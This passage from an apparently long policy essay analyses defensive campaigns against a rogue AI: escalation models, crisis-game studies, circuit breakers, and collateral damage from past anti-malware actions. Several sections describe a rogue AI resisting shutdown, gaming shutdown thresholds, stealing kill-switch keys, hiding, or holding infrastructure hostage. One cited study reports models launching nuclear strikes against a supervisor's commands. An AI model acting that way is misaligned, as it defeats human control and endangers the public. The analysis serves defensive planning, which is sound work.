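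- *t* is time in minutes, so d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are the rates at which the two levels change.
- *a* is how strongly the defender reacts to the rogue AI's activity, and *b* is how strongly the rogue AI reacts to the defender's.
- *m* and *n* are the rates at which each side's activity dies down by itself, because of its cost or because of built-in limits.
- *g* and *h* are constant pressures to act whatever the opponent does, such as the defender's standing orders and the rogue AI's own goals.

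The system is stable if *mn* is greater than *ab*. Activity then settles at a fixed level, which may still be high if *g* and *h* are large. If *ab* is greater than *mn*, the reactions outweigh the damping, and activity grows without limit.

Take a symmetric case with invented numbers: *a* = *b* = 1.2 and *m* = *n* = 1 per minute, with *g* and *h* at zero. Adding the two equations gives a rule for the total activity *s* = *x* + *y*:

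d*s*/d*t* = (1.2 − 1) *s* = 0.2 *s*

The total therefore grows as e^(0.2*t*) and doubles about every three and a half minutes. Suppose that automated systems on both sides keep acting while an official takes 30 minutes to decide whether to order a network shutdown. In that time, activity grows by a factor of e^6, or about 400. If *g* and *h* are positive, activity eventually grows by the same factor every 30 minutes. That delay is realistic, since OpenAI reportedly gives its responders 30 minutes to check an alert.

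Small changes in how strongly the two sides react make a very large difference over half an hour, but a much smaller one over five minutes. The figures below show total activity as a multiple of its starting level, with *m* = *n* = 1 and no constant pressures.

| Strength of reaction (*a* = *b*) | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 400 |
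| 1.3 | 4.5 | 8,100 |

Nobody has measured these coefficients for AI systems, so the model cannot predict how fast a real exchange would grow. But it helps explain why restraint by one side might be enough to stop the growth. Stability depends on the product of *a* and *b*, so if the defender lowers *a* to 0.8 while the rogue AI's *b* stays at 1.2, the product is 0.96 and activity slowly dies down.

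However, the model also assumes that every defensive strike provokes the rogue AI. A strike that destroys some of its computers could instead reduce its activity, which would make *b* negative. With *a*, *m* and *n* positive, the system would then always be stable. Much of the disagreement about aggressive defense therefore depends on whether strikes remove a rogue AI's capacity faster than they provoke a response. This could change during a campaign, since strikes might work well while the rogue AI occupies ten machines but badly once it has thousands of copies.

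The equations leave out other important things. Targets are finite, so real growth would slow as the rogue AI ran out of machines to enter. The coefficients stay fixed even though both sides learn. People can decide to stop, and an AI system may deliberately hold back. The model also measures only the amount of activity, not its severity or location. A rogue AI that copies itself would grow even if the defender did nothing. If it doubled every ten minutes, it would be eight times as large after half an hour.

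### Pre-emption and hostage-taking

An attack on a rogue AI might cause it to act earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the rogue AI launches a major attack on its opponents, it has a 10% chance of success today and a 50% chance after months of preparation. If nobody is hunting it, it has a 90% chance of surviving until it is ready, so waiting gives it a 45% chance of success. If a defensive campaign cuts its chance of survival to 15%, waiting gives it only a 7.5% chance, which is worse than the 10% chance from attacking immediately. Gruetzemacher raises a similar possibility, that systems that expect to be replaced soon might take significant risks while they still can.

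The rogue AI could also hold infrastructure hostage, for example by taking control of a power company's systems and threatening to disable them if the defenders continue. Dubber and Lazar write that states already have reasons to build this kind of threat into their own weapons, because disrupting electricity, fuel or water puts strong pressure on a government. They also describe a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate if an attack cut its state off from cyberspace. If a rogue AI had such a system, containing it could be dangerous, because cutting its connections would trigger the retaliation.

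There are good reasons to doubt that a rogue AI would make such a threat. The threat would reveal the AI's presence and perhaps which systems it controls. Carrying it out would remove the AI's leverage and might cut off the electricity it runs on. Hiding could serve it better. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained rogue AI would probably stay hidden, because a long silence would tempt governments to restore the infrastructure. Dubber and Lazar likewise expect a rogue cyber agent to keep a low profile and be active only occasionally.

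A rogue AI might also try to bargain, for example by offering to release a system in exchange for being left alone. But the defenders could not verify that it had deleted its other copies, and it could not be sure that they would keep their promise. Either side might still negotiate to gain time.

Hiding is attractive to a rogue AI only while it is likely to work. A slow campaign that finds one copy after another creates the strongest reason to attack early, because the surviving copies can infer that they will be found too. Defenders could weaken that reason by protecting likely targets before they start searching. In the invented example, protection that cuts an immediate attack's chance of success from 10% to 5% makes waiting the better choice again, which gives the defenders time to find the remaining copies. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that resilient infrastructure would deter a rogue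 AI by making the outcome of a takeover attempt less certain.

### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US stock prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. It is a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another faster than people could intervene.

A trader had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 stock index. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed contracts back and forth, which was described in the official report as a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). This raised the trading volume even though few lasting buyers had appeared, and the higher volume made the algorithm sell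 faster. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilized, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Slides from the securities regulator, the SEC (2010), also date the rebound to this pause. The selling algorithm kept running until 2:51, so the pause turned the E-Mini around by interrupting the chain of reactions, without removing the seller.

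The pause did not protect the whole market. Some individual stocks later traded for as little as a cent, and exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades. Prices had not fallen far enough to trigger the market-wide halts then in force. Regulators soon added pauses for individual stocks, and in 2013 they introduced price bands and lower thresholds for halting the whole market. Falling prices triggered those market-wide halts four times in March 2020. But more halts are not always better. On August 24, 2015, exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts, which made it harder for traders to price funds whose underlying stocks had stopped trading.

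Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation of the Flash Crash did not convince everyone in the industry. The futures regulator's list, CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, dates the main findings to September 30, almost five months after the crash. In 2015 US authorities accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash with deceptive orders, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year. His share of the blame is still contested. Even so, investigators took years to identify a manipulator in an event they had first explained as an accident, and people responding to a fast AI incident would have only minutes to tell whether it was deliberate or accidental.

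In his 2018 book *Army of None*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre draws on the Flash Crash to argue that opposing autonomous weapons could start a "flash war", in which machines react to each other and escalate a conflict before leaders understand it. A financial exchange can halt trading for everyone on it, but no one can halt both sides in a war. A defensive campaign has the same problem, because a rogue AI would not obey a halt either. The comparison with trading is weaker on speed, since traders can complete thousands of transactions in a second, while a new intrusion may take an AI system hours.

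### Language models in crisis games

Researchers can use simulated crises to observe how AI systems behave when their opponents react to them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single language model played the leaders of all eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

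All five models showed some escalation, even when the game started without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear actions made up 0.21% of its choices and 0.20% of Llama-2-Chat's, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. GPT-3.5 once justified a pre-emptive full nuclear attack as a way to neutralize a rival's new nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They gave some nations conflicting goals, and actions in the game took effect immediately.

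Those models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear-armed states. The two models in a game moved simultaneously. Every turn, each one assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

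The models crossed the following thresholds in these shares of their games:

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that crossed the tactical-use threshold. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

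GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is the closest evidence for early action by a threatened AI. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne attributes the change to the prospect of defeat at a fixed time, but he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed. The tournament was also small, no humans played it for comparison, and every game had to produce a winner. A real rogue AI might have options that the game did not offer, such as hiding.

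A later experiment shows how strongly such results depend on the design. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for a single decision after nine fixed rounds of escalation. The opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win. When victory was already certain, GPT-5.2, which had looked restrained in Payne's open-ended games, recommended a nuclear launch in all 30 English-language runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet's rate fell to zero in Japanese, but it rose to 93% when the model was instructed to do all its analysis in English.

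Operators may be able to change those conditions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before each move reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random reduced the score by 48%. Some escalation remained, and the study did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. Elbaum and Panter consider calls to restrict such models in national security premature, but a result from one small model is weak evidence for that. Instructions may also fail. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

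In a defensive campaign, operators could give calming instructions only to their own AI. Richardson's model implies that restraint on one side might be enough to prevent escalation. But in Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. A defender that limits its response would have to keep blocking the rogue AI effectively, or its restraint might invite further attacks.

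### The record of restraint in cyber conflict

Cyber operations between states have seldom escalated. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20, mostly at a low level. States have hacked each other many times since then, but few of these hacks have led to military force. Unlike the crisis games, these conflicts involved real opponents, but people made the important decisions in them.

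Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explained this restraint in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). Gaining access to a valuable target often takes a long time, so a state may have no suitable response ready when it is attacked. The effects of a cyber operation are usually limited and hard to predict. Secrecy also lets leaders ignore an attack without losing face. In a survey experiment published the same year, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate after a cyberattack than after other attacks with the same effects.

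AI reduces the first of these obstacles, the time needed to prepare. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, expects both attackers and defenders to work at machine speed, with attackers having the advantage. But the median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's test took 15.4 hours to break into a hardened network. An exchange might therefore move quickly on machines that both sides can already reach, and slow down whenever either side has to break into a new, well-protected network. People would then have some time to decide before the conflict spread to that network.

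Cyber operations by AI should also have limited effects, because an AI system faces the same backup generators and manual controls as a human hacker. The political reasons for restraint apply less well to a conflict with a rogue AI. A government that ignores a foreign hack can expect to coexist with the other state afterwards, whereas a defensive campaign against a rogue AI aims to eliminate it. A rogue AI has no voters to reassure or cities to protect, and it may have nothing to gain from restraint once the defenders have found it. The defenders answer to a public that would pressure them to act against a visible rogue AI.

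The historical record is therefore a good reason not to assume that every cyber exchange will escalate out of control, but it is much less reassuring about a campaign in which one side expects to be destroyed.

### Circuit breakers and authorized steps

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents because separating the systems that are reacting to one another ends the danger. He compares them to trading halts, equipment that disconnects parts of a power grid when the frequency becomes abnormal, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. People then investigate and restart the systems, preferably in a safe mode that allows checks first.

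An adversary may use the pause created by a circuit breaker to copy itself and resume its attack after the reset, so Gruetzemacher prefers sustained steps against a rogue AI. More severe steps would need approval from a higher authority. His escalation ladder serves mainly to match the response to the danger and to control who may authorize it, whereas nuclear strategists used theirs partly to signal resolve. He considers circuit breakers politically easy enough to install now, but authorizing severe steps would require arrangements at the level of national security.

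An adversary could also exploit the breaker's threshold, as China's experience with trading halts suggests. In January 2016 China introduced automatic halts, which closed its stock markets early on two of the first four trading days. Critics argued that the rule had worsened the fall in prices because traders hurried to sell before the next halt. Regulators suspended it within the week. A rogue AI that knew what would trigger a network shutdown might likewise act just before the shutdown, or stay slightly below the threshold. It might also trigger the shutdown deliberately to disable the defenders' communications.

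The distinction between accidents and attacks helps only if defenders know which one they face. An accident may look like an attack, and the Flash Crash shows that manipulation can hide inside an apparent accident. Defenders who mistake an attack for an accident may restart too early, while waiting for high-level approval during an accident may let the damage run its course. A sensible compromise would be to start with short, automatic interruptions of specific connections and prevent an automatic reset until someone has ruled out an adversary, because briefly isolating one network usually does less harm than a wrong guess in either direction.

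Automatic action becomes much harder to justify as its consequences grow. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure because false alarms would be so harmful. A system that checked every hour whether to cut a country's power, and gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks, would still have about an 8% chance of causing at least one needless blackout each year. Gruetzemacher makes a possible exception for extreme cases in which a loss of control has already damaged people's ability to respond, but he would set the threshold for such a breaker very high.

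### The cost of waiting for approval

Human approval can prevent mistakes, but the rogue AI may spread while the defenders wait. Suppose the rogue AI holds ten machines, doubles that number every ten minutes, and does one unit of damage for each additional machine. The defensive AI proposes a strike with a 5% chance of hitting the wrong target, which would do 1,000 units of damage, so the expected damage from a mistake is 50 units.

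If a ten-minute review catches 60% of mistakes, it prevents 30 units of expected damage but gives the rogue AI time to do ten units of damage. A 30-minute review that catches 90% of mistakes prevents 45 units, but the rogue AI has taken 70 more machines by then. In this invented case, only the shorter review is worthwhile. For a strike that could disable a hospital, the possible damage might be great enough to justify the longer review.

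The need for higher authorization makes this problem worse, because the most severe steps may take the longest to approve. To shorten the wait, governments can name deputies in advance, define the evidence that would justify each step, and agree with network owners on when defenders may enter. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators may even need standing orders for a shutdown in case they cannot reach the people in charge. But a rogue AI that cut communications could then lead operators to shut down infrastructure without a decision from anyone in authority.

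Operators can require human approval for destructive methods and entry into new networks while still letting a defensive AI block connections at machine speed, up to a fixed hourly limit, on networks whose owners have consented. People would then control how severe the AI's actions are and where they happen, even if the number of actions rises. A rogue AI could exploit this by moving to networks whose owners had not consented, so defenders would need to get consent from as many owners as possible before an incident.

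## Damage to bystanders' machines and essential services

A rogue AI would probably have to steal its computing power, so most of a campaign against it would take place on other people's computers. A copy of it might share a machine with a clinic's appointment system or a factory's order book. Defenders would have to act on that machine to remove the copy, whether they used a hunter-killer AI or a much simpler program. They would seldom know what else the machine does, and its owner may not know that the rogue AI is there.

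A countermeasure can harm such bystanders in three ways:

- It can use up the capacity of their machines and networks, so that ordinary work slows down or stops.
- It can break the software on their machines, sometimes permanently.
- It can remove something their machines depend on, such as the service that translates website names into numerical addresses.

All three have happened in campaigns against ordinary malware. The people responsible said they were trying to make the internet safer, but they caused damage. No AI took part, so these campaigns are analogies.

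### Using up capacity

Vermeer proposes releasing "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and compete with the rogue AI for computing power wherever it has spread. They would use up capacity on purpose by running useless calculations, much as criminals' hidden programs use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Vermeer compares their release to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that another species is taking over. He credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms that escaped from simulations and "went feral".

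The vermin would need the break-in skills of a hunter-killer AI and the ability to modify themselves to suit new surroundings and evade the rogue AI. Vermeer is unsure whether they could adapt fast enough, and he notes that the rogue AI might already have made its machines immune to them.

The machines' owners would also lose capacity. Suppose a computer divides its processor time equally among the programs that want it, and the owner's program and the rogue AI each get half. The defenders would need to run eight vermin processes to reduce the rogue AI's share to 10%, and this would reduce the owner's share to 10% as well. The vermin could spare the owner's program if they could tell the two apart, but defenders with that ability might do better to remove the rogue AI directly.

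The trade-off is less severe when the two programs need different hardware. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors, which most office software hardly uses. Vermin that occupied only those processors might deprive the rogue AI of computing power while barely disrupting an accountant's work, but they could do more harm to a hospital that uses the processors to analyze scans.

Nobody is known to have built digital vermin, but a well-meant program has spread by itself before. In August 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself across networks) called Blaster infected more than 100,000 Windows computers within a week. On August 18 another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw Blaster had used. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw and restarted the machine. It also sent out so many signals in search of other computers that it swamped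 company networks and blocked access to critical servers, according to InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*. Many computers in one company might also download the patch at the same time, adding to the congestion, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*.

Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). It also affected email and shared files on the network, which then had 96,815 users. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reported that the trouble was confined to the unclassified part of the network. The original worm, Blaster, had not harmed the network because the Navy's antivirus software had protected it.

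Welchia also disrupted other organizations' networks. At the State Department, it severely slowed the network, and staff cut communications between domestic and overseas offices while they removed it, according to InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*. Theresa Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, told colleagues that the worm had effectively stopped all traffic on her network, which was also affected by a power outage. After reading about the Navy, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) called the episode "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

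It is hard to say how much good Welchia did in return. It presumably patched many computers whose owners would not have done so themselves. But the security company Symantec complained that it kept administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, and a year later Blaster was still active on tens of thousands of networks. Installing one patch would probably achieve even less against a rogue AI, because AI-driven worms can adapt their attacks to each target instead of relying on a fixed set of flaws, as *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) concludes.

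### An off switch that the opponent can use

Vermeer's concern that a rogue AI could exploit the vermin's kill switch has a precedent, though in that case a defender stopped an attacker's worm. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm was encrypting files on computers around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it received an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the unregistered address in the code and registered it, which halted most of the worm's spread within hours. WannaCry's creators may not have meant the check as a kill switch, but anyone who read the code could use it as one.

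Defenders could make their off switch harder to misuse by having the vermin accept a stop order only if it carries a digital signature made with a secret key. A rogue AI could then study every line of the code and still be unable to forge the order. But it might steal the key, and it could block the genuine order on machines it controls, which would leave the vermin running there after the crisis.

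Another option is an expiry date, which needs no incoming message but doesn't limit the harm a program does at the start. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004, but by then it had done most of its damage, since the congestion was worst in the first days. A rogue AI could also change a machine's clock to make the program expire early.

If vermin rewrite their own code, a few copies may lose the switch by accident. With ten million copies and an error rate of one in a million, about ten would ignore the stop order. Once the other copies stopped, these ten would have little competition and could spread again. A reliable switch is therefore most important, and hardest to guarantee, in vermin that can evolve. Defenders could bar copies from changing the switch, but that would give the rogue AI a fixed feature it could use to recognize the vermin.

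### Breaking the machines

A defender may decide to break an insecure machine rather than leave it for the attacker to use. BrickerBot's anonymous creator acted on this reasoning. The program was discovered in April 2017. The previous year, malware called Mirai had taken over hundreds of thousands of poorly protected cameras, routers and other connected devices and used them to attack internet services. BrickerBot searched for similar devices and entered them through the manufacturers' built-in passwords, according to ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), an alert from the US government's team for industrial security.

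According to Tripwire, a security company's publication, BrickerBot's author claimed that the program first tried to repair a device's security and disabled the device only if this failed. It disabled devices by overwriting their storage with random data. A broken device could not join an attack, and its owner would complain to the manufacturer.

On April 10, 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian telecommunications company, lost internet and telephone service when their modems failed. They had to take the modems to the company's offices, which soon ran out of replacements. The last customers got working equipment on April 22, according to Security Intelligence, IBM's security publication. By contrast, when Mirai disrupted more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers' modems, the company restored them within hours by sending out new software, as Slashdot's *US ISP Goes Down As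 Two Malware Families Go To War* noted. A company can often repair an infected modem remotely, but may have to repair or replace it by hand if its software no longer works.

When two hostile programs attack the same device, its owner may never find out which one broke it. BrickerBot probably played a part in the Sierra Tel outage. Its author confirmed that it was active on the network but said that other malware had just infected the same modems. In India, malware affected about 60,000 modems of the state company BSNL in July 2017, and Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* leaves open whether BrickerBot was responsible.

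The total damage is also uncertain. BrickerBot's author retired after claiming to have disabled over 10 million devices. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* repeats that number, but nobody has independently confirmed it. SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* reports that he considered the project a technical success.

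A defender can also break machines by mistake, even when their owners have agreed to run its software. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attackers. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers a routine file describing new kinds of suspicious behavior. The file made the software look for 21 pieces of data when it had only 20, so it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

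A fault in one small file caused the crashes, with no attacker involved. The computers could not download the correction while they kept crashing, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Deep access makes defensive software effective against hidden intruders, but it also lets an error disable the whole machine. A program meant to remove a rogue AI would need at least as much access, and its makers would write it in a hurry for machines they had never seen.

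### Removing something that others depend on

A countermeasure can make a bystander's computer useless without touching it. In June 2014 Microsoft wanted to stop criminals who were infecting Windows computers with malware and controlling them through No-IP, a company that provides dynamic DNS. This service gives a home computer or security camera a fixed name on the internet even when its numerical address changes. Microsoft did not notify No-IP before obtaining a court order that gave it control of 23 of the company's domains. It intended to block 18,472 harmful addresses under those domains (the figure is from CRN's *Microsoft Gives Back Some Domains Seized From No-IP.com*) and let the rest work normally.

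Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic. Nearly 5 million names stopped working, and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). The digital-rights group EFF calculated that the order was 99.6% overbroad, meaning only about four in every thousand affected names were targets. The share of active targets may have been even smaller, because No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that it could find only a little over 2,000 of the listed addresses still active. By that count, Microsoft cut off more than 2,000 other names for each active target.

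Microsoft blamed the outage on a "technical error" and said it had restored service by the next morning (Techdirt, *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'*, 2014), but some customers stayed offline for nearly a week (Lemos, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, 2014). Microsoft returned No-IP's domains and the two companies settled. No-IP maintained that its own staff would have cut off the criminals if Microsoft had reported them.

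The seizure did have benefits. Microsoft counted more than 7.4 million infected Windows users, and Securelist (2014), a publication of the security company Kaspersky, judged that the action dealt a major blow to many criminal and espionage operations. But Securelist expected the attackers to switch to hacked websites and direct IP addresses. A rogue AI could make the same switch much faster, perhaps while the bystanders were still offline.

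Microsoft had an accurate enough list of targets and meant to spare everyone else, but failed to do so because anyone who takes over a shared service also takes on the work of running it for all its other users. Defenders who seized a cloud provider's login system to lock out a rogue AI would face the same problem and would need the provider's staff and equipment to keep legitimate customers connected.

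### Removals that stayed limited

Some interventions on other people's computers have caused little or no reported harm. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of the PlugX malware from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used it to steal information. French police led the wider operation with the security company Sekoia.io.

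The infected computers regularly contacted a server at a fixed address that Sekoia.io had gained control of. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the server, the FBI could send it this command, which stopped PlugX and deleted its files. The FBI tested the command beforehand and found that it did not affect the computer's normal functions or collect the owner's data. The FBI worked under nine warrants from August 2024 to early January 2025 and arranged for internet providers to notify the owners.

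An FBI operation in 2021 was similarly narrow. Hackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small programs that let them return. With a court's permission, the FBI used the hackers' access to delete web shells from hundreds of servers. It did not patch the servers or search them for other malware. This left some owners vulnerable but avoided changes that might have broken their email.

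The court's approval does not by itself explain why these operations went better than Welchia or the No-IP seizure, since a federal judge had approved the seizure too. Several practical differences were probably more important:

- The FBI knew exactly which program it was removing, and every copy behaved in nearly the same way.
- It deleted a specific program or file and changed nothing else, whereas Welchia installed a patch and restarted the computer.
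- The countermeasure did not spread by itself. In the PlugX case, infected computers came to the server, so the FBI had no need to search the internet for them.
- The FBI could test its method first because nobody was fighting back, and it could stop sending commands at any time.

Defenders would lose most of these advantages against a rogue AI. It would have no reason to include a command for its own deletion, its copies might differ from one machine to the next, and it could change its methods as soon as the first copies disappeared. The precedents are more useful for the later stages of a campaign, when defenders have contained the rogue AI and are clearing known files from machines it no longer controls. They would then have time to identify the files, test the removal and ask a court for permission. They could also leave patching to the owners, as the FBI did, though a surviving copy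 might return through any machine left unpatched.

### Staged release

Defenders can release any countermeasure to a few machines first, which limits the damage if it has an unknown fault. Suppose a countermeasure is intended for 10 million machines and breaks 0.5% of those it reaches. Releasing it to all of them at once would disable 50,000 machines. If the defenders start with 10,000 machines and wait, about 50 will fail, which is enough for them to notice the fault and stop the release.

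A first stage can also miss a fault. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen machines fails, the defenders can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, 3,000 of the 10 million machines would still fail. Rare equipment is especially easy to miss. If the countermeasure breaks one model of hospital device, and only 100 of the 10 million machines are that model, a random first stage of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Defenders would have to test such devices deliberately.

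CrowdStrike had not used staged release for the type of file that failed, and introduced it afterwards. A small first stage would almost certainly have revealed the fault, since affected computers crashed within minutes. Other faults take longer to appear; a program that slowly fills a disk might seem harmless for a day.

If the opponent spreads fast, it can take over many more machines while the defender waits. In its first hours, the Blaster worm doubled the number of infected machines about every nine minutes. A rogue AI that must find its own way into each network may be much slower. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours in AISI's hardened simulation is one indication of how long a difficult target could take. The figures below show how much more a rogue AI would control after a pause if nothing else slowed it.

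| Time to double | Growth in a one-hour pause | Growth in a six-hour pause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | About 100 times | Limited only by the number of vulnerable machines |
| 1 hour | 2 times | 64 times |
| 15 hours | 5% | 32% |

Defenders can use these numbers to estimate how long to pause. If the countermeasure has a 20% chance of containing the fault described above, a first stage prevents about 10,000 failures on average. If each new machine the rogue AI takes is as harmful as one the defenders break, the pause is worthwhile as long as the rogue AI takes fewer than about 10,000 more machines in the meantime. A rogue AI that starts with 1,000 machines would reach that limit in roughly half an hour if its holdings double every nine minutes, three and a half hours if they double every hour, and just over two days if they double every 15 hours.

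The assumption of equal harm can be wrong. A shorter wait would be justified if the rogue AI were close to causing a catastrophe, and a longer one if the countermeasure might break ventilators.

The Navy's experience in 2003 shows that testing a patch before installing it can leave a network exposed. A month before Welchia arrived, Microsoft had released a patch that would have kept it out. The Navy was still testing the patch because earlier ones had caused trouble, and it planned to install it the week Welchia arrived. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, later wished the Navy had acted two days sooner. He still thought caution usually worked, but told Route Fifty that "sometimes it penalizes you".

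An intelligent opponent creates problems that the Navy did not face. The rogue AI would learn from the first stage how the countermeasure works, and could use the pause to prepare its other copies. It could also deliberately crash some of the first 10,000 machines to make the defenders halt a sound release, or send false reports that failing machines were healthy.

Defenders could shorten the pause by preparing before an emergency. They could keep a set of common computers and industrial devices for testing, and agree with some owners to use their machines for the first stage. They would also need separate ways to check whether those machines still worked, such as phoning the people who use them. But staged release is possible only if the defenders decide which machines receive the program. A countermeasure that spreads by itself, like Welchia or digital vermin, could spread beyond the first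 group within minutes unless its makers required it to get permission before entering each new machine.

### From office computers to essential services

A broken office computer can lead to a much larger failure. The most destructive example so far is the NotPetya malware, which was an attack rather than a countermeasure but shows how far damage can spread beyond its intended target. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. Within hours it had spread through the Ukrainian offices of international companies to their networks abroad, making the computers it reached permanently unusable.

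NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to an estimate by the journalist Andy Greenberg that Guan and colleagues cite. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and interrupted vaccine production at the American drug maker Merck. It even reached companies in Russia. A defensive program meant for one country could do similar harm if it spread in the same way.

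Shared credentials helped NotPetya spread so far. It also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, but patched computers were still at risk because the malware collected passwords from the memory of each machine it entered and used them to log in to others. If an administrator had signed in to one infected computer, NotPetya might gain access to every computer that administrator managed. A defensive AI that used administrators' accounts to remove a rogue AI would have the same reach, and a faulty command could affect everything those accounts control.

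Shared suppliers connect organizations that have no other link. NotPetya disabled a transcription service, run by the software company Nuance, that many U.S. hospitals relied on for their medical records. In the CrowdStrike outage, airlines, banks and emergency call centers failed on the same morning because they had bought the same product. Shared suppliers also make recovery harder. Neighboring hospitals usually help one another when one loses its systems, but they cannot if they all depend on the supplier that failed.

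Power companies and waterworks normally separate their office networks from the industrial equipment that opens valves and switches, but the separation is often incomplete. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It generated so much traffic that a display of safety readings was unavailable for almost five hours. Nobody was in danger, because the reactor had been out of service for months. Slammer used up network capacity in much the same way that Welchia did later that year.

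Equipment that still works can become dangerous when operators can't monitor it. During the blackout of August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio power company's control room. The operators did not realize that their transmission lines were failing one after another, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A programming error and overgrown trees caused the blackout, not an attack. A countermeasure that froze a few monitoring computers could leave operators equally unaware, even if it damaged no generators or pumps.

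Damage then spreads from one service to others that depend on it. Water companies need electricity for their pumps. Hospitals need both electricity and water, and pharmacies need a working payment system. In Ukraine, NotPetya hit banks, hospitals, power companies and the card readers in Kyiv's metro on the same day. Backup generators and manual procedures can usually contain such failures, but only for hours or days. A campaign that disabled computers faster than technicians could repair them might outlast the backups.

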